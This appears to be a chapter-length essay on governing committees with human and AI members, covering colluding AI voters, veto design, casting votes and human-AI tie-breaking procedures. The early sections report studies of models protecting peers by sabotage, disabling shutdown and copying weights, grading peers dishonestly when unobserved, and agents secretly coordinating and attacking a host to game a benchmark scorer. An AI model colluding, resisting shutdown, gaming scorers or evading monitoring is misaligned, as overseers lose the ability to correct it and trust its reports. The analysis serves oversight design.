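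Agents that collude without being told to may leave different traces. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it did no better than chance. The agents in those episodes had openly discussed accepting each other's work in their messages, so a simple classifier based on word counts did well, and their organisation could have discovered the collusion by reading the messages.

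### Protecting another AI system

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a paper from a team at UC Berkeley, suggests that a committee's AI members might not be neutral about shutting down or replacing another AI member. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that threatened another AI system. All eight sometimes acted to protect it, for example by introducing errors into their work, disabling a shutdown process or copying the other system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

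Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the work, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models only learned from documents that another system existed and how it had behaved towards them. They protected even systems that had been uncooperative, but did so more often when the other system had been cooperative. The highest rate in any case was 99%.

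Nobody knows why the models do this. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions two possible explanations, neither of which requires the models to care about each other. Models may imitate the loyalty they find in human writing, or their training to avoid causing harm may extend too far and cover the deletion of another model.

The scenarios were artificial. According to the technology news site DIGIT, they took place in a fictional company called OpenBrain, where one agent had to assess another's performance or manage the server that held that other agent's weights. A model in such a scenario faces an obvious threat and has the means to stop it, which may be rare in practice. It may also recognise that it is in a test, or treat the situation as a story with an expected ending. These doubts apply more to the exact rates than to the basic finding, since a model that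 protects a peer in an invented company could do the same in a similar real one.

The models in these tests had to sabotage something, whereas a committee member can protect a colleague just by voting no. Voting this way breaks no rule, so it could be more common than sabotage and would be much harder to criticise.

In the committee of three people and four AI members, the people need at least one AI vote to pass anything, so the AI members could vote together to defeat a motion to shut one of them down. Excusing only the affected member wouldn't change this. If all four had to step aside and the people decided by majority, two people could pass the motion. Such a rule would extend the conflict-of-interest rule for directors to a whole class of members.

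Excusing AI members from a vote on whether to replace another AI member may not be enough if they also supply the evidence. Fortune describes agents that graded a peer accurately when they appeared to be observed and inflated its scores when they didn't. The people voting would need performance figures that don't come from the AI member's AI colleagues.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI wasn't studying collusion and had meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

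About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through software they shared for installing packages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They worked together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that they carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

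The group was surprisingly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. The group also developed conventions for managing the work, including one called "VETO".

METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period under investigation, and relied heavily on AI agents, which it warns are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Its data also lacked a small part of the activity. Still, the incident counters the objection to the laboratory studies that agents collude only when a researcher sets up a channel or suggests the idea, because these agents created the channel themselves. Many also faced a demand that they could not meet honestly, as in the game by Shi and colleagues.

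### Countermeasures a committee could use

The committee could deny its AI members a private channel, which should make deliberate coordination harder. *Colosseum* found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion. But agents in the game by Shi and colleagues colluded through their ordinary messages or without making any agreement. The Hugging Face incident also shows that nominally separating agents is not enough if they share tools or storage. A committee that wants its AI members to judge independently would have to test whether they can communicate through the document system.

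Another way to try to prevent collusion is to combine different models. When Cahyono paired a colluding agent with a new partner from a different model and left the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The results depended heavily on which models were paired. Two fresh agents, one GPT-6-Luna and one Gemini, started colluding in only 1 or 2 of 15 runs, while all 15 fresh DeepSeek pairs did. Mixing models therefore helps only if the added models are unlikely to collude.

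In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, GPT-4.1 almost always accepted the secret hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused, so the alliance formed in only 3% of cases. Using different models may also reduce errors that the members share without coordinating.

The evidence that wiping agents' memories stops collusion is strong but narrow. Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair once the reward had stopped. If the reward continued, fresh DeepSeek agents were soon colluding in 79% of episodes, so a committee would have to repeat the wipe or remove the incentive. Deleting only part of the memory usually failed. When Cahyono removed the messages, the private notes or the stated reasons for past verdicts, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. A full wipe would also make an AI board member like SKAI less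 useful, since it is valuable partly because it can draw on past decisions.

The best-supported measure is to write rules that AI members can satisfy. If they can't read all the documents in the time available, the charter could let them record that they could not verify a proposal, without counting this as an error. But a workable rule does not guarantee careful checking. In the version of the game where agents could send the full log, Luo and colleagues found that untrained agents still accepted without it in 47.5% of verdicts. Some of these agents had received nearly all of the log or a copy in a slightly different format, but the figure was still 35% under a more lenient count.

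Researchers are also adapting measures against human cartels for use on AI systems. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-Agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) covers this work in general, and Cahyono describes several individual trials. Liu and colleagues reduced collusion by making agents pay a deposit that they lost if caught. Agrawal and colleagues reduced coordination between sellers in simulated auctions by combining monitoring with limits on messages. In a simulated market, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prompt forbidding collusion was unreliable, but an enforced rule worked. A sentence in the charter telling AI members to vote independently would be similarly unreliable.

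## How a human veto works and what it cannot stop

A human veto works even if the AI members ignore a charter instruction to vote independently. If the person who holds the veto objects to a project, the project gets no money, even if the AI bloc's four votes would have been enough to fund it.

### From the proposal to the objection

Someone drafts a motion, the members vote on it, and the veto holder has a set time to object. The charter has to specify who may do each of these things, how long the holder has, and what happens if the holder doesn't reply. If silence counts as consent, a motion the members have approved passes even when the holder is ill or has too much to read. Counting silence as an objection means the holder has to approve every motion, so the committee can act only as fast as that person can read them.

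*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a design for deciding whether an AI agent may take a risky action on a company's cloud systems, such as shutting down a server. Several evaluators look at the same request, and each approves, rejects or abstains. A single rejection from a designated veto holder stops the action, and so does a set number of rejections overall. Otherwise, the action goes ahead if enough evaluators approve. If too few do, the system escalates the request for further review.

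The prototype has seven evaluators. Six are programs, and the seventh passes the request to a person. High-risk actions need four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator. For protected systems, the person has a veto, and so do the two programs that check what else depends on the system.

Only an explicit rejection counts as a veto, so if the person doesn't answer, the six programs can supply the four approvals themselves and an action can go ahead without any person having read the request. The operator can instead require the person's answer, in which case a missing answer leads to escalation. The person has the same right to object under either setting.

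He and Yu also limit how long an approval lasts. Permission for a destructive action typically expires after five minutes, so an agent can't use it much later, when the facts may have changed. They tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests. This is evidence that software can apply such rules, but not that people would use the veto well.

### Vetoes that only delay

Some vetoes reject a motion for good, while others only return it for another vote. If the same majority can pass the motion again after 30 days, four AI members who vote together only have to wait. The delay still helps against honest mistakes, because the people can check a figure or ask an outside expert, and the AI members may change their votes when they see the answer. It can also stop a motion that is worthless after a certain date, such as a motion to bid in an auction.

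A committee can also let a larger majority overrule a veto. The US Congress, for example, needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the president's veto. If the seven-member committee required five votes to overrule a veto, the AI bloc would have to win over one person, or two if it required six.

### One holder, any holder or a majority

A veto can be held by one named person, by each of the three people, or by any two of them acting together. To compare these rules, suppose the AI bloc votes for every motion and only a final veto can stop one. Suppose also that each person, judging independently, spots a bad motion 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a good one 10% of the time.

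| Who can stop a motion | Bad motions that survive | Good motions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 40% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three together | 35.2% | 2.8% |

If any one of the three people can block a motion, a bad motion survives only when all three miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. A good motion also needs all three to let it through, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so 27.1% of good motions fail.

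A veto that requires two people to object blocks fewer good motions than a veto held by one person, because two people seldom make the same false objection by chance. It also blocks slightly more bad motions.

Whether one person should be able to veto a motion alone depends on how common bad motions are. If 20 out of 100 motions are bad, a one-person veto stops about 6 more bad motions than a two-person veto, but also about 19 more good ones. The one-person veto is then worthwhile only if funding a bad project does more than 3.4 times as much harm as refusing a good one. If 50 are bad, it stops about 14 more bad motions and 12 more good ones, so it is the better rule even when the two mistakes are equally harmful.

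With each new veto holder, the extra share of bad motions stopped shrinks faster than the extra share of good motions stopped. A fourth person with a veto would stop another 3.8% of all bad motions and another 7.3% of all good ones.

Adding veto holders doesn't always make a committee more cautious, either, because a veto gives power to whoever is happiest with the default, who may not be the most careful member. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposal for AI chips that enforce internationally agreed rules. In its basic version, a small set of approvers, probably major states, must all sign each change to the rules. Any approver can therefore veto a new restriction, so the one least worried about risk determines how strict the rules become. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them worries very little.

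Aarne and Petrie consider passing changes by a large majority instead. But then the other states could collude against one state, for example by slowing down the type of chip it mainly uses. For this reason, they expect powerful states to insist on their own veto. A person on a mixed committee might want a personal veto, rather than a share in a joint one, for the same reason.

### When the holders read the same briefing

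The three people may all rely on one briefing, which an AI member may have written. Suppose that for a quarter of bad motions, the briefing leaves out the problem and nobody spots it. For the other three quarters, each person spots the problem 80% of the time, so each still catches 60% of bad motions overall.

But if any of the three can object, 25.6% of bad motions now survive, up from 6.4%. Even with a hundred readers of the same briefing, at least 25% would survive. Adding two more holders to the first used to stop a further 33.6% of all bad motions, but now it stops only 14.4%.

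The veto may still block as many good motions even when its benefit falls. If people's false objections come from their own tastes or misreadings, the briefing doesn't lead them to object to the same motions, and 27.1% of good motions still fail.

Giving one person a separate source helps more than adding readers of the briefing. If one person gets the facts directly from the applicant and catches 60% of bad motions whatever the briefing contains, only 11.2% of bad motions survive.

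### What a proposer can get past a veto

So far the motions have been simply good or bad, but a proposer who knows about the veto can write one that the holder will only just accept. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer gains from this. They had in mind officials who propose a school budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law has set in advance, such as last year's budget or none at all.

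For example, a mixed committee might set a project's annual budget. The ideal budget is 4 million for the person with the veto and 10 million for the AI members, who write the proposals. Each side prefers a budget closer to its ideal, and the person accepts an offer that is exactly as good as the default.

The person's ideal budget is 4. If the budget defaults to 0 when nothing passes, the person will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is, and the AI members propose 8. If the default is 3, only 1 away from the ideal, the person will accept no more than 5, so the AI members have to offer 5.

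| Default | What the person accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Only 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | Stays at 6 |

In the first case the person holds an absolute veto but still ends up with twice the budget they wanted, which leaves them no better off than if the committee had funded nothing. The veto protects them from anything worse than that default, and the proposer takes any gain beyond it.

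The person would therefore gain more here from writing the proposal than from holding the veto. If the person could propose a budget and the AI bloc could only block it, the person would propose 4, and the AI bloc would accept because it prefers 4 to 0. If the default were 6, the budget would stay at 6 whoever wrote the proposals, because the person would veto any increase and the AI bloc would block any cut.

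The default matters just as much, and the one that looks safest can be the worst for the people. If the rule is "no money unless a person agrees" and the organisation can't do without the project, the AI members can use the prospect of no money to get a large budget. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off when officials may spend something without asking them. In the example, letting the AI members spend 3 without approval would reduce the final budget from 8 to 5. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that making government programmes justify their budgets from zero could give the agencies more power.

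Oregon school districts often had a fallback budget of zero or close to it, because the law tied the amount they could raise without a vote to a figure from 1916. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) studied a change in the law that, from 1987 to 1990, let a district whose voters rejected its proposal spend at least as much as in the previous year. They found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the fallback.

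Oregon's voters were choosing school budgets, and the model behind the example is very simple. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In the model, there is only one vote, and the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. A person who expects many more votes might refuse 8 today to get better offers later. AI members who are unsure of the person's limit might offer 6 or 7 to be safe, although a long record of past vetoes would help them estimate it.

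The person may also not know what a proposal would do. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know the status quo better than the new alternative and are unsure what the proposer wants. His model includes credible endorsements and a cost for getting a proposal onto the ballot. Voters can infer from this cost that the proposer expects to gain, because nobody would pay it otherwise. A mixed committee may lose this clue, since an AI member can draft another proposal at almost no cost.

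### Repeated proposals

An AI member that can draft proposals easily can also make a series of them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who has several rounds and can adapt each proposal to the last result. Whatever passes becomes the default for the next round. In many settings, the proposer gets exactly the outcome it wants, whatever the original default was, even though the voters anticipate later rounds.

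Suppose a committee has three people, who each run a department with a budget of 30, and AI members who want all 90 for a project of their own. Two of the people must object to veto a motion. The AI members propose taking the 30 from one department, then from another, then from the last. At each step, two of the three people lose nothing, so a token payment is enough to win their support.

The people can foresee this, but that doesn't help them much. If they refuse the first cut, the AI members still have two rounds left, which is enough to empty two of the three departments. Two people would end up with nothing anyway, so they have no reason to refuse. They could save their budgets by all promising to reject every cut, but Ali and colleagues assume that voters can't bind themselves in this way. Three people who trust each other might be able to keep such a promise.

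If each person has a veto, the plan fails because the head of the first department objects. A veto held by one named person protects that person's department but not the other two. The proof by Ali and colleagues covers every voting rule that gives no single voter a veto, provided the proposer can add transfers of money or favours to the motion. So the joint veto, which did well against honest mistakes, is the weakest of the three against a proposer who plays the people off against each other.

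Repeating proposals gives less power when the committee decides only one issue at a time. In the earlier budget example, a second round wouldn't get the AI members past 8, because the person would refuse anything higher. Ali and colleagues found that a proposer facing a simple majority usually needs at least three issues to combine, or a way to make transfers. Limiting each motion to one subject would remove much of the proposer's advantage.

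A known deadline can also help the proposer, because voters must then choose between the last offer and the default. According to Ali and colleagues, the proposer had much less power in earlier models without a deadline, because voters could always reopen the question.

### When doing nothing is the harm

A human veto can't reverse a no vote, so it can't stop AI members from voting down changes to a default they are content with. If a hospital committee uses a faulty program to rank patients by urgency, and its four AI members vote down a motion to replace it, the program stays in use. If the AI members also set the agenda, they may be able to keep the motion from coming to a vote.

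The organisation could change the default by setting an end date for the hospital's contract for the program. The AI bloc would then need to pass a renewal to keep the program, and a human veto of the renewal would end it. Aarne and Petrie describe the same idea for AI chips. Each set of rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and a chip locks down if it has no valid rules when that time runs out.

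But an expiry date lets any approver refuse to sign until the others give it what it wants, because they all lose the use of their chips if the rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules while the dispute lasts. But if an extension needs only one or a few signatures, approvers could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones running. Another option is for the chips to fall back on restrictive basic rules instead of locking down completely. This would make a refusal less damaging but would be technically hard to build.

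In the hospital, two of the three people might have the right to extend the contract for a month while the committee looks for a replacement. This keeps one person from using the deadline as leverage, and it lets the people avoid choosing between a faulty program and no program.

The direct remedy is a human override, but it also lets the people reverse the AI members when they are right. Suppose the three people, with the same abilities as in the table of vetoes, vote among themselves on every motion the AI bloc rejects, and two votes are enough to pass it. They would rescue 97.2% of the good motions but also pass 35.2% of the bad ones. If rejecting a good motion is as harmful as passing a bad one, the override does more good than harm only when fewer than about 73% of the rejected motions are bad.

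If all three people must agree to override a rejection, they pass only 6.4% of the bad motions and 72.9% of the good ones. The override then does more good than harm unless over 92% of the rejected motions are bad. But one person who misjudges the case can leave the faulty program in place.

An organisation can also save the override for emergencies. He and Yu allow an emergency procedure with different approval requirements, but the system still records the reasons, limits what the action may do and requires a review afterwards. Emergency permission typically lasts two minutes. The procedure works better for an urgent shutdown than for a slow decline that never looks like an emergency on any one day.

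### Letting the most demanding member decide

An organisation that gives one person a veto has to choose that person. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) has a result that bears on this choice. Akkar studied a committee that has to approve or block a policy without knowing whether it is good. All members want to approve good policies and block bad ones, but some need to be surer than others before they approve. An outside lobbyist wants the policy approved whether or not it is good.

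The lobbyist first designs a test of the policy, at no cost, and must publish the result. Each member can then pay to investigate further in private before the committee votes. Akkar proves that the committee does best if the most demanding member decides alone. No other voting rule approves more good policies, blocks more bad ones or lets members spend less on investigations.

A demanding decision-maker gets better information from a lobbyist who only wants a yes. For example, a policy may be equally likely to be good or bad, and a committee member may want to be 80% sure that it is good before approving it. The lobbyist's best test either proves the policy bad or leaves it 80% likely to be good, so the member approves every good policy and a quarter of the bad ones. If the member needed to be only 60% sure, the lobbyist could use a looser test that lets through two thirds of the bad ones.

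Other voting rules can't improve on this. Evidence that convinces the most demanding member would also convince everyone else, so the lobbyist can use the same strict test under any rule. He would switch tests only to win more approvals, and since all the good policies already pass, any additional policies approved would be bad.

Akkar's decision-maker can approve a policy alone, which a veto holder can't do. But if the AI members vote yes on everything, as the lobbyist in the model would, a person with a veto also decides every outcome alone. Akkar's result is then a reason to give the veto to the person who is hardest to convince, who may not be the most senior.

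Whether this holds for AI members who supply the committee's information depends mostly on whether they can hide an unwelcome test result. The lobbyist in Akkar's model can't, but an AI member that writes a briefing may see the evidence first and then choose what to include. The committee could get closer to the model by requiring AI members to describe their test in advance and having someone else run it and publish the outcome.

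The main model also assumes that the lobbyist can design any test he likes. Akkar shows that this matters with an example in which only two tests are available. One leaves the policy either 20% or 80% likely to be good, and the other either proves it bad or leaves it 60% likely to be good. If the member who wants 80% certainty decides, the committee approves 80% of the good policies and 20% of the bad ones. If a member who is satisfied with 60% decides, it approves all the good policies but two thirds of the bad ones, so neither member is better in every respect. AI members that must work with whatever data exist are probably closer to this example than to the main model.

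A more basic problem is that the lobbyist always wants approval. If the AI members want to block a motion whether or not it is good, the same reasoning supports giving the decision to the person hardest to talk out of approving, who could well be someone else. An organisation that doesn't know which way its AI members lean can't tell from this result whom to choose, and whoever it chooses becomes the one person the AI members need to persuade.

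The proof also assumes that members expect nobody else to investigate once the lobbyist has provided enough evidence. Akkar acknowledges that members might instead expect their colleagues to keep investigating, but leaves open what would happen then.

In the model, the decision-maker never pays for an investigation, because the lobbyist provides enough evidence to make one unnecessary. The lobbyist does so because the decision-maker would otherwise investigate. If an investigation is too expensive to be a credible threat, the lobbyist can provide less evidence. A veto holder with the time and money to check the AI members' claims may therefore receive better information from them, even if the veto holder rarely checks.

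## Giving a person the tie-breaking vote

A veto can block any motion, but a tie-breaking vote counts only when the other votes are evenly divided. How often that happens depends on the number of members, whether the chair also has an ordinary vote, and whether the AI members vote together.

### When the casting vote matters

Suppose a committee has three people and three AI members, and one of the people chairs it. If the chair votes only on ties, the other five can't tie when they all vote, and the three AI members can outvote the two remaining people by voting together. The chair therefore needs an ordinary vote as well. If the six members then split three to three, the chair's side wins. According to *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018), the International Court of Justice and the constitutional courts of France, Italy and Spain use this kind of casting vote.

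If the AI bloc votes yes and all three people vote no, the motion fails even without the casting vote, because three votes out of six are not a majority. The casting vote matters when the people want a motion and the AI bloc opposes it. The chair can then pass the motion on a tie, which a veto holder could not do.

But this works only if the three people agree. If any one of them votes with the AI bloc, the bloc wins four to two and there is no tie to break. The casting vote therefore gives the chair no more power against the bloc than either of the other two people has.

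Standard measures of voting power can hide this. *The flip side of power* explains that a chair with a casting vote is decisive more often than other members if everyone votes at random. In the committee of six, the chair could change the result in 62.5% of the ways the others can vote, and each other member in 25%. But if the AI members vote as a bloc, the chair's figure falls to 25%, the same as for each of the other two people, and the bloc's is 75%.

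A casting vote is also weak protection against bad motions. Suppose again that each person independently spots 60% of bad motions and that the AI bloc votes for everything. A bad motion fails only if all three people object, and the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. So 78.4% of bad motions pass, compared with 40% when one named person has a veto. If a fourth person chairs and votes only on ties, 87% pass, because that person has to spot the problem as well.

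A committee that eliminates options over several rounds may have to break several ties. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) proves that, under some of these procedures, working out whether the chair can make a particular option win by breaking ties is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters with four or five options, since a computer can try every combination of tie-breaks.

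### The chair's paradox

With three or more options, a chair who has a casting vote as well as an ordinary vote can do worse than with the ordinary vote alone. The voting theorist Robin Farquharson showed this in 1969, and Brams, Felsenthal and Maoz later found two related paradoxes.

Suppose a human chair and two AI members have to choose one of three suppliers, x, y or z. One AI represents the finance department and the other the research department. Each member votes for one supplier, and the supplier with the most votes wins. If all three vote differently, the chair's choice wins.

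| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chair | x | y | z |
| Finance AI | y | z | x |
| Research AI | z | x | y |

If everyone votes for their favourite, there is a three-way tie and the chair gets x. But suppose each member knows the others' rankings and votes to get the best result it can by its own ranking.

The chair votes for x. If the two AI members choose the same supplier, they have a majority and the chair's vote changes nothing. If they choose different suppliers, the chair's choice wins. Voting for x is therefore never worse than voting for another supplier, and is sometimes better.

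The research AI won't vote for y, its worst option, because voting for z gives it a result at least as good whatever the others do.

The finance AI can work out both of these things. If it votes for its favourite, y, nobody else will, and x, its least favourite, wins. If it votes for z, which it prefers to x, z has a chance of winning, so it votes for z. The research AI also votes for z, its favourite, and z wins two to one.

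The chair ends up with their worst option, even though the AI members want different suppliers and have exchanged no messages. The casting vote gives the AI members a reason to vote together, because the chair gets x whenever their votes split.

A written tie-breaking rule can have the same effect. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013) uses the same three rankings and settles ties in the order x, y, z. This order seems to favour the voter who prefers x, but that voter still ends up with z. The paper also considers leaving ties unresolved, with each voter valuing a three-way tie as much as their middle option. Nobody then gains by abandoning their favourite, so the voter who prefers x does better than under the tie-breaking rule.

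The chair and the finance AI both prefer y to z, so the chair could promise to vote for y if the finance AI does too. But once the finance AI votes for y, the chair can get x by breaking the promise and voting for x, so the casting vote makes the promise hard to believe. One solution is for the chair to vote first, openly and irrevocably, for y. The finance AI then votes for y too, and the chair gets their middle option instead of their worst.

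Controlling the agenda would help the chair more than a casting vote. Suppose the committee first votes between x and z, and then between the winner and y. If z wins the first vote, y will beat it in the second, because the chair and the finance AI both prefer y. If x wins the first vote, it will beat y, because the chair and the research AI both prefer x. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, so the chair and the research AI both vote for x. The chair gets x without a casting vote, even though everyone votes strategically.

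### Whether AI members would vote this way

The paradox needs members who disagree in a particular way. For any ranking by the chair, the other two members can rank the suppliers in 36 combinations, and only two produce the cycle in the example. However, *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited* finds that over all possible strict rankings, a chair facing strategic voters is less likely than the other members to get what the chair wants. It also finds that the chair becomes the most successful member if voters can be indifferent between options, as an AI member that rates suppliers out of five often would be.

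If the two AI members have the same ranking, there is no paradox, because they simply outvote the chair.

The members also have to know what the chair wants. In *The Bayesian chair voting game*, Granic shows that if they don't, the chair's favourite can win even when everyone votes strategically, and his laboratory results closely matched the theory. So a chair could benefit from keeping their preference private before the vote. But AI members that have read years of minutes may be able to predict it anyway, in which case the chair would do better to vote first.

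Even with full knowledge, the outcome depends on how the AI members expect each other to vote. Suppose the research AI expects the finance AI to vote for y. The research AI can't get z by itself, so it might as well vote for x, its middle option. If the finance AI expects that vote, it can't get z either and might as well vote for y. Then x wins, and neither AI member could do better by changing only its own vote.

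In *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, Alós-Ferrer (2022) found that both this outcome and the paradoxical one pass a standard test of whether a voting pattern stays stable when voters occasionally make mistakes. Only the paradoxical outcome passes a stricter test, which assumes that voters make mistakes that are worse for them much less often than milder ones. It might be easier for two copies of the same model than for two people to predict each other and settle on z.

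When people play this game, the chair often wins. Granic and Wagner had 96 participants in Konstanz play four rounds for money, with different partners each time and no communication. The chair's favourite won in 56% of the group votes and the chair's worst option in 40%. Only 37% of the group votes followed the predicted pattern, in which the chair votes for their favourite and both others vote for the chair's worst option.

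The casting vote decided few of these results. In 79% of the chair's wins, another player, usually the one with the research AI's ranking, had also voted for x. That player voted for x 43% of the time, even though voting for z would have earned about 4 euros more on average. Players expected a three-way tie in 55% of votes, but only 14% ended in one.

Some players may have deferred to the chair. When chairs had earned the position by doing well in an earlier task, players with the research AI's ranking were 36 percentage points more likely to support them in the first round, but this difference had disappeared by the fourth. In a second experiment, with 120 participants in Vienna, the chair's favourite won 48% of the votes and the chair's worst option 45%, and support for the chair declined with experience. An earlier paper, *Tie-Breaking Power in Committees* (Wagner and Granic, 2017), attributed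 the chair's advantage largely to the other members' limited strategic thinking.

A human chair can't assume that AI members will defer or miss the best strategy. No published experiment appears to have tested language models in this game, so how they would vote is uncertain, but it probably depends largely on their instructions. An AI member told to name the best supplier and vote for it would vote honestly, and the chair would get x. An AI member told to get the best result for its department has a reason to vote strategically. Agents that remember past votes could also learn to vote strategically, much as the agents in the game by Shi and colleagues learned to approve each other's work.

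### One person, one AI system and a second person

So far the members have wanted different things. If they all want the right answer, a tie-breaking vote can make the group more accurate. In a hybrid confirmation tree, for example, a person and an AI system judge independently, and a second person decides only if the two disagree.

The answer is right in three situations. The first person and the AI system may both be right, or only one of them may be right and the second person may side with that one. If each person is right with probability p and the AI system with probability m, and all three judge independently, then:

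Accuracy = pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp

If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI system is right 90% of the time, this gives the right answer 92.8% of the time (0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928), compared with 89.6% for a majority of three such people.

The formula simplifies to p² + 2p(1 − p)m. The first term is the probability that both people would be right, in which case the answer is right whatever the AI system chooses. The second is the probability that only one of them would be right and the AI system is also right. The procedure therefore gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and one AI system, but it skips the second person when their vote can't change the result. Although the second person is the official tie-breaker, the AI system decides every case on which the two people would disagree.

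When people are right 80% of the time, the procedure beats a majority of three people if the AI system is right more than 80% of the time. It beats the AI system alone only if the AI system is right less than about 94% of the time. It does worse than a single person if the AI system is right less than half the time.

The procedure also needs fewer people. The first person and the AI system in the example disagree in 26% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.26 people per case. A majority vote that calls a third person only when the first two people disagree uses an average of 2.32.

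### How it compares with a human majority

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing datasets. Two were about diagnosing skin cancer, two about forecasting world events, one about spotting deepfake videos and one about predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. The researchers calculated what each combination of two people and an AI system would have decided, using answers that the people and AI systems had already given separately.

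The procedure was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six datasets. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for the arrest predictions to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer datasets, and the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. In five of the datasets, people's answers were more closely correlated with one another than with the AI system's answers, which limits the benefit of adding people.

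But the AI system alone was more accurate than the procedure on every dataset. The reason to use the procedure in these cases would be to have a person approve every answer, even though the answers would be somewhat less accurate.

The researchers also set each AI system's threshold for saying yes at the level that made the procedure most accurate, which could have exaggerated the gains. When they chose the threshold using some of the cases and tested it on the rest, the results held.

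### Independent judgment or AI advice

An organisation could instead show people the AI system's answer and let them decide. *Beyond AI advice*, from some of the same researchers, compares the two approaches on ten datasets covering medical diagnosis, misinformation, online reviews and arrest predictions. Together, the datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people.

The hybrid confirmation tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

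Adding explanations to the AI system's advice usually didn't make people as accurate as the tree. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received explanations, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three worse results came from a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on this task, so a human tie-breaker was little better than chance.

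The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the tie. In five datasets, the researchers sorted people into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tie-breaker, the tree was more accurate than advice by 17 percentage points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points when the first person was a high performer. With a low performer as tie-breaker, it was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate than advice. An organisation with one excellent expert should probably reserve that person for breaking ties.

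These comparisons slightly favour the tree, because it uses up to two people per case while the advised person works alone. The researchers also simulated the tie-breakers, using answers people had given without AI advice. Real tie-breakers would know that a colleague and an AI system had disagreed, and might try to guess which was right. Hiding the two answers from the tie-breaker would bring the procedure closer to the one tested.

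### When the AI system is wrong

When the AI system was wrong, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI, a weakness that matters for safety. The tree was still more accurate than advised people overall, because it beat them by 10.4 points when the AI system was right, which was 77% of the time. If these differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage over advised people once the AI system was right less than about 53% of the time.

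The difference comes from how people settled disagreements with the AI system.

| Who settled the disagreement | Accepted a right AI answer | Rejected a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker without AI advice | 71% | 47% |
| Person with AI advice | 34% | 80% |

In 100 typical cases, the AI system disagreed with the first person in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the rates in the table, tie-breakers would settle about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and advised people would settle between 17 and 18 correctly. If the AI system had instead been right in 13 and wrong in 21, tie-breakers would settle about 19 correctly and advised people about 21.

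The advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their 80% doesn't show that they were good at spotting AI errors. This stubbornness hurts when the AI system is good and helps when it is bad. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, and they often made the same mistake as the AI system, probably because some of the cases it got wrong were hard for people too.

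If the AI system is always wrong, m is 0 and the formula reduces to p², the probability that both people are right. When each person is right 80% of the time, the tree is right in 64% of cases, so adding an AI system and a second person makes the decision worse than leaving it to one person. In real cases the figure may be even lower, because the formula assumes that the AI system's errors don't fall on cases that people also find hard.

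An organisation would soon notice an AI system that was always wrong. It would be much harder to notice one that gave the wrong answer in only 1 case out of 100, which it chose to serve some other aim. The tree would then be right about 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% with an honest AI system that is right 90% of the time. But in the cases the AI system chose, the tree would still be right only 64% of the time.

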